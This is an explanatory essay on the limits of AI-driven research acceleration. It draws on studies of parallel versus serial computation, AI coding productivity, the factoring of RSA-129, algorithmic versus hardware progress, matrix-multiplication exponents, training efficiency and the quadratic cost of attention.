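AutomatedCorp has both faster researchers and more of them, and a given increase in speed helps more than the same increase in numbers. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that a 50-fold increase in staff raises output only about threefold, because large groups are hard to coordinate. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one.

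In principle, one processor that is 1,000 times faster can do the work of 1,000 slow ones by taking their jobs in turn. The slow processors can match the fast one only if the job can be divided. For example, one processor needs 1,023 successive additions to add up 1,024 numbers, but 512 processors can finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. This problem belongs to a class called NC, which contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a number of rounds bounded by a power of log n, where n is the length of the input.

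Every problem in NC is also in P, but most theorists believe that some problems in P are outside NC. The most likely candidates are the P-complete problems. Every problem in P can be converted into any one of these by a method that runs fast in parallel, so a fast parallel algorithm for one P-complete problem would give one for every problem in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a given circuit of logic gates on a given input. A computer can easily evaluate the gates in order, but nobody knows a fast parallel method that works for every circuit.

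*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many problems in machine learning are also inherently serial. One of its examples is Rule 110, a pattern that grows row by row from a line of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Working out 1,000 rows of 1,000 cells takes a million updates. With one processor for each cell in a row, a computer can update a whole row at once and finish in 1,000 rounds. More processors would help very little, because each row depends on the one before, but processors that ran 1,000 times faster would finish 1,000 times sooner.

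The same is true of simulating colliding particles, since a billiard table can in principle be arranged to carry out any computation. This limits how far a fast thinker can replace experiments with simulations by buying more processors, because some simulations need faster processors.

Language models do much of their computing in parallel, and each pass through the network has a fixed number of layers. A written chain of reasoning adds serial steps, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues report that longer chains of reasoning did better on four mathematics benchmarks than a majority vote among separate attempts with the same total number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues got more mixed results when they compared one long attempt with ten short ones, but they counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, which is an easier standard to meet than a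 majority vote.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory concerns worst cases. A parallel method may still solve most instances that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. Parallel processors can also speed up work on a serial problem a lot before adding more of them stops helping, as the Rule 110 example shows.

Members of a group know different things and try different approaches, an advantage that the processor argument leaves out. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a single fast mind could also vary its approach over time. The history of science doesn't settle how much this matters. One commenter under the guide estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, as the number of scientists rose by a similar factor. The commenter blamed poor organisation, while others thought that earlier scientists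 had made the easy discoveries. If the easy discoveries are running out, a fast mind would face the same difficulty as a large group.

### What faster coding has changed so far

Software development is the best place to test these ideas because AI has sped up one stage of the work far more than the others. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

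Developers who used every generation of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (recorded batches of changes to a program). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. Taken separately, agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code written by 741% but releases by only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights on the two inputs, chosen here for illustration, that elasticity gives

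Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished output, X is the amount of code arriving from the earlier stage and H is human effort. If X and H both start at 1, doubling X raises Y by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law has the same form with exponents of −1, and with equal weights it would allow output to double. So the bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues estimate is tighter than the one in Amdahl's formula.

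More software hasn't yet led to more use, either. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where the gains could be larger.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

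The figure of 52 measures how much faster the code ran, so it doesn't mean that Claude does research 52 times faster than a person. The result still shows a way around Amdahl's law, because an AI that speeds up training code shortens the experiments that researchers wait for. But the task had a fixed goal and an automatic test of success, and code that expert engineers have already optimised probably has less room for improvement.

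The gains are smaller when Anthropic measures broader work. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it. Choosing which experiments to run still depends heavily on people, and running them still takes computing power.

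Some of these slow parts may speed up too. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer check proposed changes, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. The share of work that counts as fixed under Amdahl's law may therefore be smaller for later models.

It is harder to tell whether AI progress as a whole has accelerated. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Anthropic's estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The estimated rate of improvement rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend is split at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is split at Opus 4.6. The second estimate depends heavily on the jump to Mythos Preview two months later, and a larger training run could cause such a jump even if AI had done none of the research.

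## How much have better algorithms delivered compared with better hardware?

The commenter under the LessWrong essay on doublings who argued for better algorithms over better hardware gave a famous example, the 129-digit number RSA-129. An early estimate was that factoring it would take about 10¹⁵ years, even on a machine that did a billion multiplications a second. Steadily improving chips would still have left hundreds of years of work, but new algorithms let people factor it "only a few years later". The original documents support the main point but not every detail.

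### Factoring RSA-129

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. RSA, an encryption method from 1977, relies on this being difficult. The product of two large primes is public, but as far as anyone knows, reading the messages requires the primes. In August 1977 *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit product, and RSA's inventors offered $100 to the first person to decode it.

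In *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, Atkins, Graff and colleagues, who won the prize in 1994, trace the old estimate to a 1977 letter by Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors. Rivest estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years (4 × 10¹⁶), but he later couldn't remember how he had obtained that figure. Atkins and colleagues suspect that he used Pollard's rho method, which needs about 4√p multiplications to find a prime factor p, and miscounted the zeros. The correct figure would then have been 4 quadrillion years.

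Faster chips alone wouldn't have been enough to factor the number in 17 years. If machines doubled in speed every two years, cutting 40 quadrillion years of work to one year would take about 55 doublings, or 110 years. Rivest's imaginary machine was also far faster than any real one, so the commenter's "hundreds of years" is reasonable. But the factoring came 17 years after the challenge, not a few, and the team used only one of the two algorithms the commenter credits, the quadratic sieve.

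The quadratic sieve looks for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. For example, when 1,649 is the number to be factored, 41² leaves a remainder of 32 and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product, 32 × 200, is 80². The product of 41 and 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. Therefore 1,649 divides 114² − 80², which equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, which gives the factorization 1,649 = 17 × 97.

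The hard part of factoring RSA-129 was finding enough remainders made up of small primes. About 600 volunteers ran the search on more than 1,600 machines for nearly eight months and collected 8.4 million of them. A supercomputer then took 45 hours to find which ones to multiply together to make squares. The first three combinations gave only the trivial answer 1 × RSA-129, and the fourth gave the two primes. Atkins and colleagues put the total computation at 4,000 to 6,000 mips-years, where one mips-year is a year's work for a computer that executes a million instructions per second.

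They also estimated how much of the progress came from algorithms alone. On Rivest's imaginary machine, the newer elliptic curve method would have had a fair chance of finding the factors in two months, 240 quadrillion times faster than his estimate. If his estimate was ten times too high, the speedup was closer to 24 quadrillion times.

Even that comparison overstates the gain from later algorithms, because Rivest's estimate was out of date almost immediately. The 1978 paper that introduced RSA gave a much lower running time for an older sieve by Richard Schroeppel. The paper's formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁷ steps for a 129-digit number, or 23 years at Rivest's assumed speed. The formula is only approximate and leaves out a final stage that takes a lot of computation, but much of the apparent progress since 1977 came from using a slow method as the baseline.

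The sieves' main advantage is that the work they need grows more slowly as n, the number to be factored, gets larger. The table shows how much more work each method needs when n grows from 129 digits to 155, the size of many RSA keys in the 1990s. Atkins and colleagues calculated the quadratic sieve's figure, and the same kind of calculation gives the other two. All three figures leave out smaller terms.

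| Method | Work grows roughly as | Extra work at 155 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Pollard's rho | n^(1/4) | 2 million times |
| Quadratic sieve | exp(√(ln n · ln ln n)) | 92 times |
| Number field sieve | exp(1.92 (ln n)^(1/3) (ln ln n)^(2/3)) | 30 times |

The number of digits in n is proportional to ln n. Pollard's rho therefore takes time exponential in the number of digits, while the two sieves fall between polynomial and exponential. The number field sieve replaces the square root in the exponent with something close to a cube root, so its lead over the quadratic sieve keeps growing as n grows. A team used it to factor a 155-digit RSA number in 1999. In 2015, the same sieve factored RSA-129 again in about a day, on computers rented for about $30.

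### Progress across many problems

Factoring may not be typical, because it became famous partly for its dramatic progress. To get a fairer sample, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, took every problem that had its own research literature and that at least one of 57 textbooks treated as important. This gave them 113 families of algorithms. They then searched more than 1,137 papers for algorithms that improved the worst-case growth rate, and compared the gains with the improvement in computer chips.

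One family of algorithms finds the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The brute-force method of 1977 tries every starting and end point and adds up the numbers between them, which takes on the order of n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 Joseph Kadane had a method that reads the list once. It keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, and records the highest total so far. For a list of a million numbers, this reduces the work from about 10¹⁸ steps to about a million.

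Few families improved this much. Just under half showed little or no improvement, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Most of that 14% went from exponential to polynomial time. The comparison with hardware depends heavily on the size of the problem.

| Problem size n | Median family's gain per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
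| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

At these problem sizes, hardware improved faster than the median algorithm family, which would have matched it only on problems with about a trillion items.

The study overstates progress in some ways and understates it in others. The first algorithm in a family is often brute force, so some of the largest gains are measured against a method nobody would have run on a million items. But Sherry and Thompson left out algorithms that give approximate answers and improvements that help only on typical inputs. They also counted a change from one exponential rate to another as no progress, because a large problem stays out of reach either way. By that rule, algorithms for NP-complete problems such as the travelling-salesman problem have not improved.

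Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, measured practical performance instead and found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware. Her method also counts practical gains on NP-complete problems such as SAT, even though no known algorithm solves them in polynomial time in the worst case.

### New programs on old machines

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared the gains from algorithms and hardware by running old SAT solvers on a computer from 2019 and modern ones on a Pentium III from 1999. SAT solvers are programs that look for values of the variables that make a logical formula true. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas, and the table shows how many it solved.

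| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the new solvers on the old machine solved 94 formulas, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 80. If a formula counts as solved when at least one solver in the group solved it, the two groups tie at 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

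The two kinds of progress also helped each other. On average, the old solvers on the old machine solved 53 formulas. The new machine alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138. Programmers had designed the new solvers for modern machines, which may explain why MapleSat19, the best solver on the new machine, was the weakest of the three new ones on the old machine. Because better hardware and better algorithms each made the other more useful, there is no single figure for the share of progress that came from algorithms.

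The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote two solvers in the same style, so comparing them shows the effect of one algorithmic idea more clearly. The older method tries values for the variables and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. The newer one also works out which choices caused the contradiction and adds a clause that rules out that combination. On the 2019 machine, the older method solved 4 formulas and the newer one 98.

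The formulas had to be small enough for a 1999 computer, so the test provides little evidence about the much larger formulas people solve now. Fichte and colleagues warn that other formulas or solvers might give a different result.

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) studied software that businesses use for planning. Linear programming finds the best value of a quantity such as profit, subject to limits such as the hours each machine can run, when all the relationships are straight lines. In mixed-integer programming, some of the variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of aeroplanes an airline flies. That restriction makes the general problem as hard as the NP-complete problems.

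| | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | about 20 times | about 9 times | about 180 times |
| Mixed-integer programming | about 20 times | about 50 times | about 1,000 times |

These averages cover only problems that both old and new programs could solve within a day. One standard set of 240 mixed-integer problems included 149 that no old program could solve in a day, even on a modern computer. The new programs typically solved these in less than two minutes.

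Koch and colleagues refuse to turn this into one overall speed-up, because it would depend on how they scored unsolved problems. Counting each one as taking one hour would give a gain of 37 times, counting it as 24 hours would give 335 times, and a heavy penalty for failure would give more than 8,000 times. This is a good reason to distrust any single number for algorithmic progress, including the 240 quadrillion for factoring. The new programs also had an advantage because their developers had tuned them on these same test problems.

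More hardware would have helped the old programs solve few of the remaining problems. Only 14 problems took them between two and 24 hours, so most were either fairly quick to solve or out of reach. Better algorithms made some of the out-of-reach problems fairly quick to solve, though each new idea tended to help with fewer problems than the last.

### Galactic algorithms

An asymptotic improvement guarantees an advantage only on large enough problems, which may be larger than any people will ever have. Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if its advantage appears only at those sizes. The best-known examples multiply matrices, or grids of numbers, an operation that makes up much of the computing in AI models.

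The ordinary method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Because the entries can themselves be matrices, a program can split each large matrix into four blocks and use the same method for each of the seven block multiplications. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the work grows as n^2.81.

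Researchers have been lowering this exponent ever since. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) describes the main method, Strassen's "laser method", and its extension by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the exponent slightly in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, with the help of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses AI to search for better programs. In October, OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that lowers the exponent to 9/4 for complex numbers. The last column below shows what each exponent would mean for matrices with a million rows if all the constants were 1.

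| Year | Exponent | Steps if the constant were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | 10¹⁸ |
| 1969 | 2.81 | 7.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1987 | 2.479 | 7.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 1.80 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 1.691 × 10¹⁴ |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 1.687 × 10¹⁴ |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 3.2 × 10¹³ |

The constants are far from 1. Sherry and Thompson know of no working program that uses the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors. In practice, programs use the ordinary method, arranged to suit the processor's memory, and occasionally a few rounds of Strassen's. Each round of Strassen's method saves one block multiplication in eight but needs 18 block additions instead of four.

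A hypothetical example shows how an algorithm becomes galactic. If a method with exponent 2.25 had a constant of 10¹⁵ and Strassen's had a constant of 1, the new method would be faster only when n^0.56 exceeded 10¹⁵. That requires matrices with nearly 10²⁷ rows, which would have more entries than the Earth has atoms.

OpenAI's AI-generated proof in October made the largest cut in the exponent since the 1980s, but it did not make any real computation faster. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of the mathematics that the company released that month, notes that the proof is non-constructive, so it does not include an algorithm, and that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since supplied an explicit algorithm with the same exponent, but such an algorithm can still have enormous constants.

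The exponent may not fall any further. In November OpenAI claimed that it is exactly 9/4, meaning that no algorithm built from ordinary arithmetic can have a lower one. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, points out that the computer-checked version of the proof covers only a narrower case, without division, and that nobody had announced an independent review. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports a conflicting claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2.

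Linear programming is a similar case. The ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time, while the standard versions of the older simplex method can take exponential time on specially built examples. But *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no version of the ellipsoid method has performed well in practice and that researchers got far better results with a form of simplex.

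Such cases seem to be exceptions. Sherry and Thompson could count the actual steps, including constants, for 65% of their algorithm families, and the gains were almost the same as those estimated from growth rates alone. They acknowledge that constants may matter more in the remaining families, because the steps of a complicated algorithm are harder to count and its constants are more likely to be large.

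### Why most gains stay local, and why NP-completeness is different

The studies agree that progress is very uneven. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which measures similar gains in AI training, also notes that some areas of computing stagnate while others improve quickly. A large gain on one problem usually does little for others, because it relies on a property specific to that problem. Kadane's method works because a negative running total can never help a later stretch, and the quadratic sieve works because of how squares behave under division, but neither fact helps with a problem like scheduling aircraft.

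Some gains on one problem do carry over to others. A lower exponent for matrix multiplication also lowers the exponent for solving systems of linear equations, because each task can be turned into the other. NP-complete problems are the extreme case, since every problem in NP can be turned into any one of them.

People can already translate any problem in NP into a mixed-integer program, but each new idea in mixed-integer solvers helps with only some problems. These ideas exploit patterns, such as symmetry, that not all problems have, and a translated problem may have none of the patterns that a solver can exploit. A polynomial-time algorithm that worked on every mixed-integer program would not depend on any pattern, so its guarantee would also hold for translated problems.

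A practical SAT algorithm could factor large numbers quickly. The statement "two unknown numbers multiply to give RSA-129" can be written as a circuit for long multiplication, and then as a SAT formula with roughly a million clauses. If the number of steps the algorithm took were the square of the number of clauses, it would need about 10¹² steps, or about 17 minutes at a billion steps per second. The person running it wouldn't need to know the quadratic sieve or any other factoring method.

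## Can the computations inside AI models be made radically cheaper?

Developers have greatly reduced the computation needed to train AI models by changing the models' design and the text they learn from. Researchers usually measure this progress by how much less computation it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. For instance, if a developer in 2025 could match a 2024 model with a third of the training computation, algorithmic efficiency rose threefold that year. The galactic algorithms for matrix multiplication haven't reduced the computation needed to train or run AI models.

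### How fast training is getting cheaper

Most people start from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that efficiency rose nearly threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, or about 22,000-fold in total. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists similar figures from other people, including Anthropic head Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. Some newer estimates are higher and much less certain.

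*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models. Three generations of Meta's Llama models each came in several sizes trained by the same method. Within a generation, doubling the training computation raised the score by about 0.12 points on average. With computation held fixed, better methods raised the score of the leading models by about 0.30 points a year, equivalent to about two and a half doublings, or a sixfold gain in efficiency.

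The sixfold estimate has a range of 1 to 50, mostly because the value of a doubling is uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain each year, and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold gain. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, they got ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. They assumed that a better method helps by the same factor at every scale, but didn't have enough data to test this.

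The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least computation, and includes gains from training done after a model has learned to predict text. A weighted average over the capability levels gives a 60-fold gain each year, almost four times the median of 16-fold. The paper forecasts a gain of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

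These catch-up figures measure how little compute someone needs to repeat what others have already done. They may be too high because later developers can prepare their models for well-known tests, and because a model that reasons at length needs less compute for training but more for inference. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

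### Small improvements and one large one

To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular improvements, a test called an ablation. Among other things, they varied the optimizer, which adjusts the network during training, and the way the network represents word order. They then measured how much computing each version needed to predict text equally well.

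Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over an older kind of network called an LSTM, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested changes, such as better training text, the total came to about 76-fold, far short of the 22,000-fold estimate.

The missing gains could come from changes that help more at larger scales. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it, while a transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets each token draw directly on the others. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. No model can bring the loss below a certain floor, because text is partly unpredictable. The excess loss above that floor fell as

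transformer: C^(−0.093)  LSTM: C^(−0.067)

where C is the amount of training computation. To halve its excess loss, a transformer therefore needs about 1,700 times more computing, and an LSTM needs about 31,000 times more. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one.

A second change was in how developers divide a training computation budget between a larger network and more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase into a larger network. With ten times the computing, their rule makes the network about 5.4 times larger and the training text only 1.9 times longer. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that the two should grow about equally, and used this rule to train a model, Chinchilla. Once the budget is large, following the older rule wastes more computing as the budget grows.

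Extrapolating both changes to a large training run of 2023 gives the gains in the table.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers that follow the 2020 rule | 352 times |
| From the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold estimate is still 6.5 times the total, and better data or many small improvements that weren't tested could explain the gap.

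The transformer thus looks like an asymptotic improvement, because its advantage grows with scale. But the evidence is a trend fitted to small models, with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The 2023 run used tens of thousands of times more computing than any of them. Raising or lowering the gap between the two exponents by 25% changes the total to as little as 485 or as much as about 36,000, even if the curves still fit the small models. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might reduce the transformer's advantage.

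If the trend is right, the gains from better algorithms have been much smaller than the headline figures for people with small computing budgets. At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny budget by current standards, the gain from 2012 to 2023 could be only about 20-fold. By comparison, hardware improved about 32-fold over ten years if it followed Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in computing power every two years. Gundlach and colleagues add that a shortage of computing could slow the discovery of new methods, because a method that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test.

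The rate of progress also depends on what researchers compare new models with. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, which makes it about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any size. As these models get larger, their efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

Better training text may matter more than this account suggests. In September 2026, Patel and Han described another set of small experiments in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with collections of text from the same years and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text raised efficiency 12-fold and newer designs raised it 3.7-fold. Together they raised it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, so these gains didn't multiply either.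 Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, and that many design changes were mainly valuable for keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

### The cost of attention

The transformer has a cost that the LSTM avoids. Its central operation, attention, takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the text's length. Each layer turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process one token, the layer

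1. multiplies the token's query by the key of each token so far, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score,
2. raises e to the power of each score, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1,
3. uses these results as weights to average the values.

For a query q, the output is therefore

Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

where kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 scores in each round of attention, and a text of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the work.

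The other steps in a layer take the same amount of work per token however long the text is, so attention accounts for little of the work in short texts. As an illustration, suppose each token is a list of d = 8,192 numbers. In a standard design, the other steps take about 12d² multiplications per token, while attention over n tokens takes about nd per token on average. The last column applies Amdahl's law.

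| Length of text in tokens | Attention's share of the work | Speed-up if attention took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.01 times |
| 10,000 | 9% | 1.1 times |
| 100,000 | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 million | 91% | 11 times |

FlashAttention, a widely used program, speeds up attention by moving less data in and out of memory. It gives the same output and calculates the same number of scores, so the improvement is a constant factor.

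### When a shortcut is possible

An asymptotic improvement has to avoid calculating a separate score for every pair of tokens. That is easy if all the scores are close to zero, because exp(x) is then close to 1 + x. The top line of the formula becomes

Σⱼ (1 + q·kⱼ) vⱼ = Σⱼ vⱼ + (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q

The two sums on the right don't depend on the query, so a computer can keep them as running totals and update them once per token. The same method works for the denominator, so the total work grows in proportion to the length of the text. The approximation is close for small scores, giving 1.1 instead of 1.105 for a score of 0.1, but far off for large ones, giving 11 instead of about 22,000 for a score of 10. Adding x²/2 and further terms improves the accuracy, but each extra term needs many more running totals.

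In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song found where such shortcuts stop working for very accurate approximations. According to *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026), their result applies when each query and key has a number of entries proportional to log n. If the size of the entries grows more slowly than √(log n), an algorithm can approximate attention in time that grows only slightly faster than n. If the entries can be as large as a constant times √(log n), then, assuming a certain hypothesis holds, no algorithm can do so in time that grows as n^1.99 or any other power below 2. At about that size, a single token can have as much weight as a large share of all the others combined, so an accurate approximation can't leave it out.

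The hypothesis is the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which holds that no SAT algorithm does much better than trying every assignment. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) states it precisely: for every ε > 0, there is a clause length k such that no algorithm can solve all formulas with N variables and clauses of length k in about 2^((1−ε)N) steps.

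A claim about exponential time can imply one about quadratic time by way of a simpler problem about pairs of lists.

1. Split the N variables of a formula into two halves. Each half has n = 2^(N/2) possible assignments.
2. For each half-assignment, write a list with one entry per clause. Enter 0 if the half-assignment already makes the clause true, and 1 if it doesn't.
3. Two half-assignments together satisfy the formula exactly when no clause has a 1 in both lists. In that case, multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero.

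Checking every pair takes about n² = 2^N steps. If someone could always find such a pair in n^1.9 steps, they could solve SAT in about 2^(0.95N) steps, which would contradict SETH. Attention also compares every pair of lists. When the entries can be large enough, a fast and accurate attention algorithm would reveal whether such a pair exists.

SETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so it could be false even if P ≠ NP. A practical SAT algorithm would refute SETH and remove this reason to think that attention needs quadratic time, but it wouldn't by itself provide a faster way to compute attention.

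Even if SETH is true, the result rules out only fast algorithms with extremely small errors, which shrink as a power of n. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) points out this limit and aims to settle whether a fast algorithm could give a rougher answer. The result also concerns the hardest inputs, and the methods KDEformer and HyperAttention run in subquadratic time when the data meet certain conditions.

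### What cheaper designs give up

Developers can also replace attention instead of approximating it. Linear attention trains a network to work with running totals like those above, and Mamba also keeps a summary of fixed size. If a text lists 100,000 names with random phone numbers, a small enough summary can't contain them all, so the model will be unable to answer some questions about them. A transformer keeps the key and value of every token, so it can look back at any entry.

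Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, proved a broader limit, which again depends on an unproven hypothesis of this kind. A transformer can find the most similar pair in a large set of documents. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can do this in truly subquadratic time, so no model that runs in subquadratic time can do it either, whatever its design.

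The limit may matter less in practice than it seems to. A subquadratic model must fail on some sets of documents, but it might still succeed on most. It could also write out a long comparison or run a program that checks every pair, although the total work would then be quadratic again.

Most recent designs are compromises between full attention and methods that need less computation. In DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, a small component scores all the earlier tokens, and full attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. At the end of a 100,000-token text, that cuts the work of full attention about 49-fold. But the small component still compares every pair of tokens, so the total work remains quadratic, with a smaller constant. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, from October 2025, has three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention, which also leaves a quadratic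 part. Another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used a similar mixture but returned to full attention for its M2 model that autumn, after its engineers found the mixture weaker at multi-step reasoning.

### AI systems that speed up AI

AI systems now search for such savings themselves. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that later helped to lower the matrix multiplication exponent, uses language models to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system made an important kernel (a small program for a single heavy operation) used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%.

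These two figures imply that the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time, so by Amdahl's law, even eliminating its running time would have shortened training by only about 5%. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention by up to 32.5% and found a way to schedule jobs that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they are all constant-factor improvements.

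AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result does improve an exponent. Two rounds of Strassen's method multiply a pair of 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a way to use 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Applying this method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix lowers the exponent from Strassen's 2.807 to 2.792. For matrices with a million rows, it uses about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

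The extra additions use up most of that saving. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that also works for ordinary real numbers, with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations. Multiplying two n × n matrices this way takes about 7.4 × n^2.792 operations in total, while a well-known version of Strassen's method takes about 6 × n^2.807. The new algorithm therefore needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about a million rows.

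AlphaEvolve's part in the August 2026 record was even smaller. Roughly 60% of the tiny reduction in the exponent came from an optimization method that Dupont and colleagues had designed before they used AlphaEvolve to refine it.

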